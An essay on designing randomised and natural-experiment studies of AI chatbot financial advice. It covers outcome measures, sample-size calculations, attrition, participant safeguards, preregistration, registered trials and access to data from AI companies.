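With participants' consent, the researchers should save each conversation about money, along with the date and the model used. For ChatGPT, that isn't enough to reconstruct why it gave a particular answer, because OpenAI says ChatGPT also draws on linked accounts and on "financial memories", which are details the user mentioned earlier, such as a loan from a parent. The researchers would need their own copies of all these records, because temporary chats don't appear in the user's history and OpenAI deletes synced account data within 30 days after a user disconnects an account.

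Researchers also have to choose between a fixed model and a commercial product that its maker can change at any time. A fixed model makes the results easier to interpret, but it may be out of date before the trial ends. Using the commercial product and logging it seems better for a trial of the help people really get, and the researchers could keep a smaller group on a fixed model to see how much the updates matter.

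People may hide a gambling debt from a chatbot if they know researchers will read the conversation. The researchers could leave a random subset of the chatbot users unrecorded and compare their account data with that of the recorded users. A large difference would suggest that recording had changed how people used the advice.

*Targeted Debt Relief and the Origins of Financial Distress* (Dobbie and Song, 2020) is a good precedent for measuring financial results. Dobbie and Song matched data on 79,739 borrowers and 709 counsellors from a randomised experiment in credit counselling to tax, bankruptcy and credit records. These records don't depend on survey responses, and they cover borrowers who stop cooperating.

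No single source covers a household's whole finances. Coffey and colleagues found that AI tools can reliably get account balances, transactions and credit scores, but retirement balances and debt terms only in some cases. There is no standard way to get data on cash income or household composition, even with consent, so researchers running a field study would have to ask participants.

Requiring people to link accounts would also exclude some of the people who most need help. One financial wellness platform told Coffey and colleagues that it had never required linking, because a requirement puts off people who have no bank account or distrust financial institutions. A trial could let these people upload statements or share only their credit file.

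### Why investment returns are a poor main outcome

Returns are a poor measure of advice because they depend far more on markets than on advice, and they also reflect how much risk people took. If the chatbot group put more into shares, its advice would look good after the market rose and bad after a crash.

Costs that people could have avoided are a better main outcome:

- **Fees.** The trial can multiply each fund's annual charge by the amount invested in it and add any charge for advice.
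- **Missed employer contributions.** Suppose an employer adds 50 cents for each dollar an employee saves, up to 6% of salary. An employee who earns $60,000 and saves 2% receives $600 a year instead of $1,800, and so misses $1,200.
- **Avoidable interest.** Someone with $5,000 in savings at 4% and a $3,000 card balance at 22% could pay off the card and be $540 a year better off.

The study should measure diversification as well as these costs, for example as the percentage of a portfolio held in individual companies' shares. Otherwise, someone who moved everything into one company's shares, with no annual fee, would count as a success.

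Debt is particularly suitable because the best way to repay it doesn't depend on attitudes to risk, as Chak, Croxson and colleagues point out in *Improving Household Debt Management with Robo-Advice*. Missed employer contributions are just as clear in principle, but the researchers need to know each plan's rules. Choukhmane, Dedyo and colleagues say comprehensive data on those rules is scarce, which is a good reason to recruit from a few plans whose rules the researchers can read.

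An early change in behaviour doesn't reliably show how much money people will save. *Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers* (Adams, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that made it harder for credit card customers to choose automatic payment of only the minimum, and made faster repayment more prominent. The trial's registration, *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers* (Adams, 2025), reports that this changed enrolment in automatic payments by 21 percentage points but had no effect on debt. Some customers chose a fixed payment close to the minimum, and others never set up automatic payments and missed more bills. A chatbot trial that counted only how many people set up a repayment plan could likewise appear successful even if their debt didn't fall.

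Attitudes are an even less direct measure of the financial results that matter. Commonwealth's *Earning Trust with Every Interaction* (2025) describes two field tests with members of a credit union, which surveyed 120 chatbot users and 380 users of the automated phone line. The surveys covered trust and experience, so we can't tell from them whether anyone ended up with more money.

### How many people the trial needs

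The usual formula for comparing the averages of two groups is

$$n \text{ per group} = 15.7 \times \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{effect}^2}$$

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ from each other. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size.

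For a difference in returns of 1 percentage point and a standard deviation of 20 points, the formula gives 15.7 × 400 / 1, or about 6,300 people per group. If only a quarter of people take up the advice and it changes nothing for the others, the average difference between the groups falls to 0.25 points, and the trial needs 16 times as many people.

| Effect on people who take up the advice | Assumed standard deviation | Needed per group if all take it up | Needed per group if a quarter do |
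|---|---|---|---|
| Returns 1 point higher | 20 points | 6,300 | 100,000 |
| Fees 0.2 points lower | 0.5 points | 100 | 1,600 |
| Interest $300 a year lower | $1,500 | 390 | 6,300 |

A trial with 100,000 people per group is barely feasible. Two groups would need about 200,000 people, and the Estonian trial included only 127,974, although it covered every eligible account holder in the country. A trial of fees could recruit the 1,600 people it needs per group from a few large employers.

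The number of people the trial needs depends heavily on take-up. The fee comparison would need about 39,000 people per group with 5% take-up, as in the German brokerage trial, but about 220 with two-thirds take-up, as in the Dallas coaching trial. Making the offer more attractive may therefore be a better use of money than recruiting more people.

These figures assume equal groups, independent participants, complete records and a single comparison. The standard deviations are illustrative. Twenty points is roughly the yearly volatility of a share portfolio, but a market crash affects both groups, so people's returns in the same year may differ by less than that. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the return comparison would still need about 25,000 people per group at 25% take-up.

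Another advantage of fees is that last year's fees predict this year's well. If the correlation between the two is 0.8, adjusting for the earlier fees removes 64% of the variance and reduces the 1,600 to about 570. Adjusting for last year's returns would help much less.

Comparing the chatbot with a human adviser is harder. If the adviser cuts fees by 0.2 points and the chatbot cuts them by 0.15, the trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to detect the difference with full take-up, and about 25,000 with 25% take-up. A trial of ordinary size could easily show that both work without showing which works better.

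### Duration, drop-out and spillovers

Fees and diversification can change within weeks, but a year's missed employer contributions take a year to observe. Two or three years of follow-up would also show whether people keep to their plans. *Personalized Information as a Tool to Improve Pension Savings* (Fuentes, Lafortune and colleagues, 2022) reports a Chilean trial in which people who received personalised information made more voluntary contributions than people who received general information. The paper describes this as a significant short-term response, which is a reason to check later balances too. To keep the results useful while AI models change, the field study's researchers could recruit in waves and publish one-year results for each wave.

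People who stop using the chatbot should stay in the analysis, because giving up is part of what happens when a company offers such a service. Missing records are a separate problem, and if 20% are lost at random, recruiting 2,000 people per group instead of 1,600 makes up for them.

Recruiting more people doesn't correct the bias if different kinds of people drop out of each group. Suppose fees average 0.6% in both groups and the chatbot has no effect. If one-tenth of the chatbot group pay 1.5%, get annoyed with the advice and withdraw their data, the average among the rest is 0.5%. The chatbot then appears to have cut fees by 0.1 percentage points, twice the difference the trial was designed to detect (0.05 points). Pension plan records reduce this risk because they continue after someone unlinks a bank account, provided the person hasn't withdrawn consent.

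The advice can also spread. Someone in the chatbot group may share it with a colleague in the ordinary-use group, and the comparison would then understate its effect. Assigning whole workplaces prevents most of this, but colleagues resemble each other, so each additional one provides less information. The required sample grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of participants in each workplace and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between workplaces. With 20 participants per workplace and a ρ of 0.05, the trial needs almost twice as many people. Couples who share their finances should always be in the same group.

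### Protecting participants

An average gain can hide serious harm to a few people. One nonprofit leader told Coffey and colleagues that advice which misreads a client's situation is most dangerous for those in greatest need. Chak and colleagues warn that vulnerable households tend to distrust new technology and override its suggestions, so automated advice could increase inequality even if it harms nobody.

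The researchers should therefore record vulnerability before assigning participants to groups. They could sort people into levels using factors from Kempermann and colleagues' client profiles, such as financial fragility and social support, then randomise within each level. If 10% of participants are highly vulnerable, a group of 1,600 will contain only 160 highly vulnerable people, too few to detect a 0.05-point difference in fees. The researchers would have to recruit such people at a much higher rate than their share of the population.

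An independent committee should check for harm while the trial runs, using rules it sets in advance. Missed payments, expensive short-term loans and early pension withdrawals are sensible warning signs. Repeated checks increase the risk of a false alarm. If the chatbot has no effect and the committee tests five times at the 5% level, it has about a 14% chance of wrongly finding an effect. One remedy is a stricter threshold of about 1.6% at each check. Suppose 64 of 1,600 people in the ordinary-use group miss a payment, compared with 96 of 1,600 in the chatbot group. The p-value is about 1%, which is below the threshold, so the committee would pause the trial.

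If a participant tells the chatbot that they are about to be evicted or have borrowed from a loan shark, a researcher who reads this should refer them to a debt counsellor without waiting for a statistical test. These referrals change the result slightly because the ordinary-use group doesn't get them, as nobody reads its conversations. Giving every participant the same list of free services at the start reduces this difference.

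### Preregistration and independence

Preregistration means publishing the plan before anyone sees the results. The plan should name one main outcome and the date for measuring it, define take-up, and list the subgroups. With four groups, several outcomes and several levels of vulnerability, a researcher who could choose which comparisons to report after seeing the results would almost certainly find a statistically significant one.

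Researchers may need data from the chatbot's maker, which makes it harder to stay independent of the company. In Guttman-Kenney's preregistered credit card experiment, the lender could review the paper before publication to check that it contained no confidential information. A contract with an AI company should limit the company to the same kind of review.

The company also shouldn't know which customers are in the trial. If it did, it could give them a better model or more careful answers than other customers get, and the results would no longer apply to the product the public uses.

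### Trials that researchers have registered

The closest registered trial is *The Impact of AI Integration in Personal Finance Education* (Chi, 2026), which researchers at Stanford and other universities are running with about 2,500 students at two large public universities. They randomly assign about 70 sections of personal finance courses to the standard curriculum, either alone or with ten purpose-built chatbots. The chatbots guide students through exercises on subjects such as budgeting, credit cards and retirement, and the exercises count towards their grades.

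The main outcomes are financial knowledge, measured with eight questions, and competence in realistic exercises. The researchers will also obtain credit records on card balances, new borrowing and late payments, but only as secondary outcomes and only for students who consent. The computer assigns sections before each semester starts, so students who consent later may already know whether their course uses AI. If the chatbots affect who consents, the credit comparison will be biased.

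Chi estimates that the smallest effect the trial can reliably detect on its main outcomes is 0.14 to 0.22 standard deviations, depending on how similar students in the same section are. With 38 students in a section and an intraclass correlation of 0.10, the trial needs 4.7 times as many students as it would with individual assignment, so about 2,600 students provide as much information as 550 independent ones. If credit scores had a standard deviation of 80 points, the smallest detectable difference would be about 11 to 18 points. Having credit records for only half the students would raise that minimum by roughly 10% to 25%.

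The trial should provide good evidence on whether guided exercises teach students to handle money. It will provide less evidence about voluntary advice, since students have to complete the exercises for their grades. Few undergraduates have a pension to move. The trial is also due to end in May 2027, around when its third semester finishes, so the last students may have little time to change their borrowing.

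In *Digital Financial Education and Consumer Credit Behaviour*, Atkinson and Di Girolamo (2026) plan a British trial that will assign about 9,000 users of a credit score app to short videos, a structured chat, a live online workshop or the ordinary app. The content is similar in the first three groups, so the researchers can isolate the effect of the format. The main outcomes, taken from credit records, are credit scores and access to credit after three months. The researchers will estimate effects both for everyone offered the material and for those who used it.

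With a little over 2,000 people in each group, the formula gives a smallest detectable effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, averaged across everyone offered the chat. If a quarter of them use it, that corresponds to an effect of about 0.35 standard deviations for those who do. The registration describes guided responses on fixed topics and doesn't mention generative AI, so the chat may be very unlike ChatGPT. Three months is also a short time for a credit score to change. The teaching was due to finish in July 2026, and the trial ends in December.

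The most recently updated relevant registration, last changed on 3 November 2026, is for D'Astous and Voigt's *Leveraging Technology to Enhance Access to Financial Advice* (2026). The trial compares customers who get no advice, advice from a planner, advice from a planner with access to AI, or advice directly from an AI. It includes the group missing from the savings-bank experiment, people advised by a human who worked without AI. But the customers divide money among six assets in a laboratory-style task, so the trial won't show what they do with their own savings.

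It also shows how hard professionals are to recruit. D'Astous and Voigt wanted 1,000 certified planners but couldn't recruit that many, so they are adding at least 150 people from an online panel who describe themselves as financial advisers. They now expect about 100 advisers with AI and 100 without. If each adviser provided one observation, the smallest detectable difference between those two groups would rise from about 0.18 standard deviations to 0.4. The registration labels and dates each amendment, so readers can see what changed.

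Other registered studies are also laboratory experiments. *Can Generative AI help Investors Avoid the Disposition Effect?* (Aamodt, 2025) randomly gives people access to ChatGPT during a trading task. None of these four registrations combines a general-purpose chatbot with records of people's own investments or pensions.

### Who holds the data

In the United States, OpenAI has unusually complete data because it can see the balances, transactions, investments and debts of users who link their accounts, alongside the questions they ask. It could run a large trial quickly, but it would be testing its own product. Elsewhere, the chatbot's maker usually has the conversations, and a study would have to link them to a bank's or pension plan's records of what users did.

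A financial regulator can help with the second half. *Do Nudges Reduce Borrowing and Consumer Confusion in the Credit Card Market?* (Adams, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2022), co-written by an FCA economist, reports two field experiments with 183,441 UK cardholders. The sample was large enough to estimate the nudges' effect on long-run debt precisely, and they didn't reduce it. But TechRadar's *I asked AI for financial advice on everyday money decisions* points out that the FCA regulates the banks and not ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Participants would therefore probably have to donate their own conversations.

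European Union law may give researchers access to some chatbot data. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* says that the extra duties apply by January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that Article 40(4) will let vetted researchers request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and the company's measures against them. Under Article 40(12), other researchers can get publicly accessible data, which wouldn't include private conversations about money.

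A study of financial advice may not qualify. The Commission's summary of systemic risks lists illegal content and risks to minors, well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security, but not financial loss. Researchers could argue that bad advice falls under fundamental rights, because Article 34 of the Act lists a high level of consumer protection as one of them. The designation is also based on ChatGPT's search function, and Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it unsettled how far the duties cover ordinary chat. Even a successful request would not provide bank or pension records, and OpenAI offers account linking only in the United States.

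The Act could still help with the problem of steering. OpenAI has announced that it will sell ads in ChatGPT across Europe, and Article 39 requires the company to publish an archive of them. Researchers could use the archive to see which financial companies are paying to appear.

### Natural experiments

When a trial is impossible, researchers can use a change that gave some people access to a tool for reasons unrelated to their finances. Daminato, Filippini and Haufler (2024) used administrative data to study the launch of a pension app in *Digitalization and Retirement Contribution Behavior*. The launch raised the chance of a voluntary contribution by 1.8 percentage points from an average of 2.8%, with larger responses among men and people on higher incomes. The app let users view their pension digitally, so a chatbot's effect could be quite different.

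OpenAI's launch of account linking looks like a similar opportunity because Pro subscribers in the US got it on 15 May 2026, about six weeks before Plus subscribers. Researchers could compare how the two groups' finances changed during those six weeks. But that is too short to measure most outcomes, and people who pay for the more expensive plan are probably richer, so changes in share prices would affect the two groups differently. The second date is also uncertain, because OpenAI gives it as 25 June but Hall (2026) reported the expansion on 30 June in *OpenAI's personal finance features for ChatGPT expands to more customers*. Researchers would need OpenAI's record of when each user got access.

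Anthropic's launch of Claude Personal Finance could be more useful. The gradual US release began on 5 November for subscribers on three paid plans, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026). Researchers could compare early and late subscribers on the same plan, as in a trial, if Anthropic chose at random who got the feature first, but not if it started with its most active users. Claude can't see investment holdings through the feature, so the comparison would suit spending and debt better than portfolios.

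In either case, the researchers should group people by the plan they had before the company announced the feature. Otherwise, someone who upgraded because they urgently wanted help with money would count as having got access by chance.
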